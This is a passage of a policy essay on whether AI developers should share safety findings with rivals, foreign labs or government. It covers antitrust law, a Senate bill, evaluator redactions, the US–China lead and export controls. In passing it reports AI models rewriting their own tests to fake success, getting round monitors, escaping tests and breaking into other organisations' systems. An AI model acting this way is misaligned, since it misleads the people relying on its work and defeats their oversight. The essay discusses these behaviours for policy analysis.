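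Companies that coordinate through a third party may still be treated as having an agreement with each other. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests their models and tells all the labs to pause work when one lab's model fails. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. The features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties for breaking it, are also good evidence of an agreement.

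Courts condemn some agreements without considering the reasons for them. These *per se* violations include fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output. For most other agreements, courts use the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Better or cheaper products count as benefits, but public safety is much harder to use as a defence. A professional society that had banned its engineers from bidding against one another on price argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act.

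Suppose the invented developer gives three rivals its test for cheating. None of them has promised to sell less, and each can still release its models at any time. If the test helps them build models that really repair programs, customers get better products. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. Now suppose the four companies agree that none of them will release a model until it cheats on fewer than 1 percent of tasks. They may be just as concerned about safety, but customers may have to wait, and no company can win them over by releasing a model before it meets that limit. A court could call this a restriction of output and condemn it *per se*.

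*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, draws the same line between promising to slow development together and promising to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. An exchange can also cross the line by accident, for example if the four companies attach planned release dates to their test results and so reveal their commercial plans to one another. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define any joint work narrowly and to keep deciding independently what to release and when.

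Coordinated delay can also be useful, but the law can make it difficult. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to give the government more time to examine new models than the 30 days requested in a recent executive order. Each company may fear losing customers if it waits alone. They could solve this by all agreeing to wait, but that would be an agreement among competitors to delay their products.

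### How large the obstacle is

Antitrust enforcers have mostly said that legitimate safety work is already legal. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once held the same post, said companies needed no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law did not prohibit it. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said requests for an exemption sounded like "moat digging", or an attempt to keep out competitors.

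The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists in November whether AI companies that slow or coordinate their releases for safety should receive special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One feared that AI companies would set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as other industries had. The question was about coordinated releases, so their opposition is weak evidence of their views on exchanging research, which needs much less protection.

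Informal reassurance from officials may not satisfy a company's lawyers, because private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses and state prosecutors do not have to follow federal policy. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, as ProMarket reports. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. A law on joint research limits damages to the actual loss, but it does not protect agreements that restrict output. Its notification procedure also suits formal joint ventures better than a quick call between two researchers.

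Just Security argues that these uncertainties are a central reason labs do not cooperate more. Its writers are not neutral, because they drafted an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of the current bill. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. The Forum has exchanged jailbreaks under existing law for more than a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption. The law therefore seems to hinder the sharing of safety findings mainly by causing caution and delay. Agreements to slow development face a much more serious legal obstacle. This difference may explain why Amodei, who wants companies to slow down together, has asked for government mediation or a waiver, while Lehane saw no need for a waiver to work on safety.

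### The Banks–Schiff bill

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect both kinds of cooperation. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It is modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mostly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Google was among the bill's supporters.

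The text goes well beyond espionage. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- theft, distillation or threatening use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by organisations they control;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
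- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates one of the risks above;
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and lend one another software, hardware, data and staff. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other purpose. A recipient would need internal controls that limit other uses. The protection for exchanging information would not cover fixing prices, dividing markets, boycotts or sharing price and cost data.

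Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. In court, a company would have to prove that it had met the conditions. The government could still get a court order to stop the cooperation if the company failed to prove this, or if the government showed that the cooperation would probably increase the risks overall.

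The bill would give the least certain protection to the safety findings that companies most want to use. It would clearly protect an exchange of jailbreaks that help people make weapons, but the method for reducing cheating is a harder case. A model that rewrites its own tests is evading human checks, so the method might fall under the fourth risk. But the method also makes a better product, and the company would have to prove that this was no more than an insubstantial part of its purpose. The recipient would also need controls to stop its engineers from using the method for commercial gain, which is difficult when the same training run makes the model both safer and a better product.

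Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the Senate bill as before the Judiciary Committee, and the House version went to the House Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 on whether to open debate on that bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The 2015 law on cyberattacks is due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

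### Who is left out

Critics object that a closed group helps the companies that are already ahead. All six members of the Forum are large American developers, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not among them. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The same concern applies to a standards body. If customers came to expect its approval, three large companies could set requirements that a start-up could not afford to meet.

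Leaving developers out also limits the gain in safety. In the example of four careful developers and one careless one, if the careful four shared only with each other, the careless one would remain as dangerous as before. Closed groups are likely to exclude careless developers, because members have little reason to trust them with sensitive details.

Supporters can reply that a group has to start small for its members to speak freely, and that it can grow later. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. The Banks–Schiff bill has no membership requirement, so two start-ups could rely on it as easily as Google and OpenAI. Small companies may gain more from it, since they have fewer lawyers to review each exchange. These are good answers for American start-ups if the Forum carries out its plan.

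The reply is weaker for foreign labs. American companies accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models, which makes an invitation unlikely, and the bill treats some Chinese AI development as a danger for companies to guard against together. A closed group can still help these labs by publishing a finding once its members have had time to act on it. The Forum, for example, alerted researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was making public. Through publication, a Chinese lab would learn of a weakness, perhaps later than its American competitors, but without the details the group had withheld.

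## The view that findings should be kept from competitors and foreign labs

A closed group keeps findings from most of the world's developers but still shares them with companies that compete for the same customers. Proponents of withholding object first to sharing with those competitors. They also argue for telling foreign labs even less, because the United States may need its lead over China to have time to be careful.

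### What a competitor would gain

In the invented case, the developer used researchers' time and a training run on scarce chips for every variant that failed. A competitor with the full recipe would need only the run that works, and could use the time and chips it saved to make its model more capable. If that happened with every finding, the company that invested most in safety would be subsidising the ones that invested least. Its shareholders might object, and their opinion counts for more now that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports.

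The recipe would also reveal things that have little to do with cheating. The list of tasks shows which skills the developer is training, and the timing of the change shows the order in which it trains them. An engineer at a rival company could learn from both without caring about safety.

A finding can also embarrass the developer or help someone sue it. A method for reducing cheating implies that the model cheated, and a dated document shows what the company knew when it sold the model. In a passage quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a customer whose software broke could use the document as evidence against the company.

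Companies sometimes publish embarrassing information. Anthropic discloses its failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the company also redacted an incident from its August risk report, although its own model, Claude, had read the passage and judged that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a training method or the company's reputation.

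### The redactions in METR's assessment

Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, starting in mid-August 2026, so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

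METR could still publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it had seen, which covered how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, how much computing power it used in different areas, and which employees had contributed to its progress. A rival could use such records to decide where to put its chips and whom to hire.

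Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. McCandlish also called the evidence commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR complained that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

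McCandlish's argument is strong because it would hold even for a company that did not care about profit. But it applies to the particular evidence METR needed. METR wanted to know how fast capabilities were growing, and the best evidence was in Anthropic's records of how it makes its models more capable. A test for cheating, or a description of how a model got around a monitor, usually does not need to include such records.

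METR found it easier to publish results about a different danger. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, none of the four companies removed anything important to its conclusions. The two exercises covered different questions, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that developers can be fairly open about AI misbehaviour while guarding what makes their research fast.

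Some of what Anthropic left out of its public risk report in August would hardly have helped a competitor. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that a figure above two was plausible. METR read both versions and judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. One more sentence in the public report acknowledging the uncertainty would have shown readers how close the company was to a limit it had set for itself.

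### Evaluators and trade secrets

Developers can answer the complaint that nobody can check them by showing the evidence only to an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting evaluators in, since some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

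To do the job well, though, evaluators have to see some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. To catch the next such incident, an evaluator has to watch models during training, and so has to see the developer's methods in use. When Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator in September, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

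In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in a story published by The Indian Express. The companies worried that an evaluator might take proprietary information to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

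A ban on working at two labs would protect secrets, but it would also stop some safety lessons from spreading. Irregular could warn several labs about its faulty tests in July because it worked for all of them. METR relies on internal rules instead. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules let an organisation work with several labs, but they require staff to keep quiet about a fault they have just seen elsewhere.

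Anthropic's terms have since become more generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

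OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

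A developer can influence a report without any such clause. METR and Redwood Research praised the access they eventually had to the Hugging Face evidence and stood by their findings. But they said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account the risk that developers would stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

Anthropic says it withholds information that would help malicious actors, commercially sensitive information about computing and training, and the causes of its research speed-up. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information as standard practice. Mowshowitz goes further than the companies' own statements and takes METR to be implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. Labs might also be withholding alignment methods that would make everyone's models safer. The phrase "training information"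 is broad enough to include such methods, but this reading is a guess that only someone with inside access could confirm.

### The argument for keeping a lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out why the company thinks democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic shares the worry, raised in the LessWrong proposal, that AI could free dictators from their dependence on human helpers, and adds that AI could shift the military balance within weeks of a new model's arrival. It therefore wants the most capable systems to appear first in countries whose governments answer to voters.

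According to the paper, if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large American lead relieves that pressure. Anthropic estimates that tighter export controls on chips, together with action against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also supports talking to Chinese experts about safety, and argues that such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

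The paper asks the government to make it easier for American labs to share technical information about distillation, and its argument doesn't require them to hide safety findings from one another. It also doesn't propose keeping all safety research from China. The case for doing that extends the paper's argument and depends on what a finding would save the recipient.

A full training recipe could save a Chinese lab considerable computing power. Anthropic's paper treats chips as the main constraint on Chinese labs, and points out that finding better training methods uses a lot of computing power. Each failed variant described in the recipe is an experiment that the lab would not have to run on its scarce chips. This might save the lab time that, unlike an American competitor, it could not have saved by spending more money.

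Suppose, for illustration, that American labs are six months ahead and spend four of those months testing a new model before they go further. They would still be two months ahead. If a published recipe saved the leading Chinese lab one month, that lead would shrink to one month. A warning that models sometimes escape from tests would barely shorten the lead, because the recipient would learn what to check but nothing about how to train. So the strategic argument is a good reason to withhold some recipes, but not warnings.

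### Why distillation makes the distrust worse

Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Such a practice would make findings harder to share, because a developer that believed a lab was already breaking its terms of service would have little faith in that lab's promise to use a shared method only for safety.

The evidence varies in quality. The American companies can see their own account records, but they compete with the labs they accuse. *2028* cites a White House memo and a unanimous vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which show that US officials take the accusation seriously but don't independently confirm it. The testimony from China is more useful. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it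 as a shortcut that spares labs from building their own data pipelines. So people with no obvious interest in helping Anthropic's case have said that the practice is common. It is much less clear how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation, since they also have talented researchers and, according to Anthropic, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad.

The paper calls distillation illicit but also asks Congress to clarify that it is illegal, which suggests that the law is less settled than "illicit" implies. Withholding safety papers would do little to stop distillation, because a lab that distils a model trains on the model's answers. The remedy is to catch the fraudulent accounts used to collect them. If the American model has learned not to fake its repairs, the copy may inherit some of that improvement.

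### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI who studies Chinese AI, discussed this claim in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States needed to get further ahead before it could comfortably slow down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

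American officials have been no more specific. In clips played on Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent describes China as far behind and wants to keep it there, while Interior Secretary Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is an estimate of the lead the United States could achieve, and the paper does not say how large the lead would have to be to start using it up.

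Qian attributes the missing number mostly to anxiety. Chinese models have trailed on general tests for the past year, yet people keep saying China is about to catch up, citing its engineers, its electricity or its data. Qian argues that none of these would let China overtake during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for computing. Its labs also train largely on the same internet as American ones, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers.

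This is a persuasive reply to people who treat every Chinese strength as a reason not to slow down, but it doesn't give the number either. A workable answer would compare the lead with the time a particular precaution takes. If a thorough safety review took three months, even a four-month lead on the least favourable test would be enough for one. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz himself thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes.

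The answer also depends on how fast the leading developers are progressing. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, six months of development now produce about as much new capability to test as a year did before. A lead of the same number of months would then leave less time to test each advance.

A lead over China does not reduce competition among American labs. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, a few American labs share the frontier. One of them might be 18 months ahead of every Chinese lab but only three weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google, and the three-week lead would probably determine when it released its next model. The lead over China gives these companies time to be careful only if they agree to use it that way, or if a government makes them.

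### Whether the secrets would stay secret

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale measures how well a company protects its model weights. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a company at level three can probably withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

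Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. The general point has better support. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither company fully reached level three. Gupta adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic admitted in August that its protections were not sufficient against state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer's were. The report contained no evidence that anyone had stolen a model.

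If Chinese intelligence can copy the weights of the best American model, keeping a safety paper from Chinese labs protects very little of the American lead. The thief would have the finished model without paying to train it, and could run it without the safeguards the developer adds for its customers. Security therefore deserves more of a developer's effort than keeping safety research secret.

Withholding findings can still have some effect, because espionage takes time and may fail, while a published method reaches every lab at once. A lab that steals a model's weights also doesn't learn from them how the developer trained it. But a method may be easier to steal than weights. A large model's weights are an enormous file that a company can secure, whereas an employee who leaves can remember a remedy like the one line added to a training prompt.

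Secrecy could then keep the finding from American start-ups and European labs, which have no spies, while a state with good hackers got it anyway. That state might be the one the developer most wanted to exclude.

Better security would make withholding more effective. But Rosen told the Financial Times that protection against states would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can see, all of which could slow their work. Anthropic has already delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security, according to the Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*. If every American lab did the same, the delay would use up about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months. That seems sensible, since a lead is not worth much if others can steal it.

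### If the trailing developer has the accident

A lead gives the leading developer time, but an accident may happen at another lab. A Chinese lab six months behind will probably match the capabilities of today's American models in about six months. If it has not learned to control such a model by then, the American lead will only have delayed the danger.

Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, according to Anthropic's own paper. When the Commerce Department's testing centre used a common jailbreak on a DeepSeek model, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for staying ahead, but they are at least as good an argument for sharing safety methods with the labs that lack them. The leading labs are not reliably careful either, since the models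 that broke into other organisations' systems this year came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Postponing a danger can still be valuable if people use the time to prepare. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected partners first. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Those flaws will be gone by the time a Chinese lab releases a similar model. Delay works for attacks that defenders can anticipate. It helps much less if a lab loses control of its own model, because the best protection then is how the lab trains and monitors the model.

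Anthropic replies that a larger lead would give the United States more influence over safety in China. The paper does not explain in detail how. A leading country could threaten to withhold chips, or it could offer something the other side wants, and safety findings are among the things it would lose least by offering. If the lead is meant to secure cooperation on safety, American developers will eventually have to share what they know.

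Other labs might lose little by waiting for a developer's safety findings. Some faults appear only in more capable models, so a lab six months behind may not need a remedy until it has built a model with the same fault. The developer could wait three or four months before publishing the remedy, which would preserve most of its advantage and still give other labs time to put the remedy into use. The risk is that a lab catching up faster than expected would encounter the fault before it had the remedy.

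## The view that government should receive findings first and decide what goes abroad

People who want the government to receive findings first think officials can judge better than companies what a foreign lab would gain, and want officials to decide which findings go abroad and when. A developer that delays publishing a remedy for three or four months is guessing how far behind the other labs are. It can read their papers and test the models they release, but it cannot see what they are training now, whereas an intelligence agency might be able to.

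### What officials could do with a finding

In the invented case, the developer knows how its remedy for cheating works and what it cost to find, but not whether a Chinese lab already has it, which would make secrecy pointless, or whether that lab is building models for the Chinese military. Officials with access to intelligence can weigh these questions. They are also accountable to voters, at least indirectly, unlike a developer's managers, who answer to investors.

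Other findings reveal a danger to systems that the developer doesn't run. If a lab learns that its agents can get past a common type of firewall, publishing the finding alerts attackers as well as defenders. A government can repair its own networks, then warn hospitals and power companies, before letting the lab publish. A lab has no authority over those organisations and often would not know whom to call.

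A government can also deal with other governments. If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have little reason to believe the lab's claim that it was an accident. It might believe the White House, which has more to lose by lying and can offer something in return. The nuclear precedents fit this view better than they fit open release, because governments decided what to share.

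How much the government adds depends on the finding. A method for training models not to cheat doesn't require officials to get servers repaired or warn hospitals, so they could usefully do only one thing with it, which is pass it on. They could give it to the developer's rivals without those companies having to agree on anything among themselves, which would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty. But they might also keep it, in which case telling the government first would have helped no one else.

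### What developers give the government now

The developers' main contact in the US government is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

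Nearly all of this is model access. The agreements also provide for information-sharing and joint research, so a developer could use them to pass on a safety finding, but CAISI did not announce that any developer had.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also asks for models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, helps develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states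 that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Models qualify based on hacking ability, so one that cheats constantly but hacks poorly would not. The developer in the invented case could comply with every part of the order without mentioning its remedy. In return, officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials.

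Another part of the order comes closer to having government receive findings and pass them on. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to look for software flaws, confirm them, rank them by urgency and help distribute repairs. This arrangement suits software flaws because a repair protects everyone who installs it. The order creates nothing similar for findings about how models behave.

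The NSA wants more than the order requires. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency as having a key role in the voluntary programme. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not confirm in August that any developer had given it an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude models with publicly available weights, which include most Chinese models, but American officials can download and test those without permission.

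The government may already be deciding more than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but does not name the models or the sources. If the report is right, the companies' participation is voluntary only in a fairly weak sense.

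### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The best recent example of telling the government first concerns encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

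The safety finding is that the companies' unreleased models can help discover weaknesses in ciphers, which other developers need to know before they release their own models. The weaknesses themselves are not safety findings, because they concern the mathematics of encryption rather than the behaviour of an AI system. The companies made the safety finding public and kept the weaknesses secret.

The discussions had been going on since the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

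On 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. These newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed the warning the next day. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but gave no specifics. At least one company outside AI also learned something in private. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security firm Cloudflare, as saying it had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

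This is roughly what supporters of the view hope for. Officials in two countries confirmed the danger, so the public did not have to rely on the companies' claims. Companies learned what to do about it without attackers learning how to exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The months of silence had a drawback, though. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until they can read it. If someone recorded messages that a company encrypted with one of the weak algorithms in September, a switch to better encryption in 2027 will not protect those messages. An earlier warning might have led some companies to switch sooner, but it might also have pointed attackers towards the weaknesses before most organisations were ready. Outsiders can't tell which danger was greater without knowing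 how hard the weaknesses are to find.

Anthropic handled an earlier discovery differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody, and it let other cryptographers check the work. The difference suggests a sensible rule, that a developer should go to the government first when someone needs time to repair a working system.

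The companies did not let the government decide everything. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both to suspend their cryptography research, and the companies appeared to confirm on 5 December that they were still running such tests. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The officials' worry about theft is also reasonable, given the state of the labs' security. The case is therefore good evidence for telling the government early, but weaker evidence for giving it the final word, because the two sides seem to have disagreed about whether to continue and the companies seem to have gone ahead.

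Applying the example to alignment raises a further difficulty. The government could tell everybody to adopt post-quantum encryption, which already existed, without revealing what was wrong with the old kind. But the method for reducing cheating is itself the finding, so officials cannot recommend it to other developers while keeping it secret. They would have to choose between letting the method spread and leaving other models with the fault.

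### What the State Department does

The State Department has two largely separate roles in deciding what goes abroad. The first is diplomacy. The department can raise a danger with a foreign government or propose an exchange of experts, but a diplomat's message neither licenses nor forbids exports by American companies. In April 2026, as part of this diplomatic role, the department sent its diplomats a cable on distillation, about what foreign labs take from American models. The cable is not a rule about what American developers may tell foreign labs about safety.

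The State Department also licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These cover a list of military items and the *technical data* needed to design, build or operate them. Suppose a company builds a targeting system for a listed missile and finds a way to stop it from mistaking ambulances for tanks. The method makes the system safer, but it is still technical data about a weapon, so the company would need the department's permission to share it privately with a foreigner. The regulations also cover *defence services*, which include training foreigners to develop or use a listed weapon. The department holds that such training can need a licence even if the teacher uses only public information. Its policy is to refuse these licences for China.

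Few alignment methods fall under the arms export rules, since those rules do not cover a general training method just because an army could use it. Most questions about sharing safety findings abroad therefore go to the Commerce Department.

### What the Commerce Department controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations. *Technology* here includes information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. A training recipe probably qualifies, since a model is a kind of software. Whether it needs a licence depends on what the technology is, which country it goes to, who receives it and what they will do with it. Much ordinary commercial technology is not on the department's control list, and companies can send it to most foreign recipients without applying for a licence.

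Whether a developer needs a licence can depend on the recipient. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, to its Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A company needs a licence to send Zhipu any technology that the regulations cover, however ordinary. A developer may also need a licence if it knows that the recipient will use the technology for nuclear weapons or military intelligence.

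If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a *deemed export*, and it can occur through a conversation in a San Francisco office or by letting a visitor read a document on a screen. The rule does not apply to American permanent residents or people with asylum. It matters to AI labs because they employ many researchers from abroad, including from China. If a method were on the control list for China, a developer could need a licence before a Chinese engineer on its own staff could work on it.

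The regulations do not cover published information. Information counts as published once anyone can obtain it and is free to pass it on, for example through a public website, a library or an open conference. The exclusion also applies to a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors or journal reviewers in any country, provided the author intends to make it public if the journal accepts it.

A separate exclusion covers *fundamental research*, research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and whose publication they have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national security reasons. Researchers who intend to publish such results can discuss them with foreign colleagues beforehand. A company's research can qualify, whereas the equivalent exclusion in the arms rules covers only accredited American universities. But if a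 lab reserves the right to cut commercial secrets from a paper, the exclusion does not cover the parts it cuts. A developer can voluntarily submit a paper for government review before publication without that alone making it controlled technology, as long as the researchers respect any limits that result.

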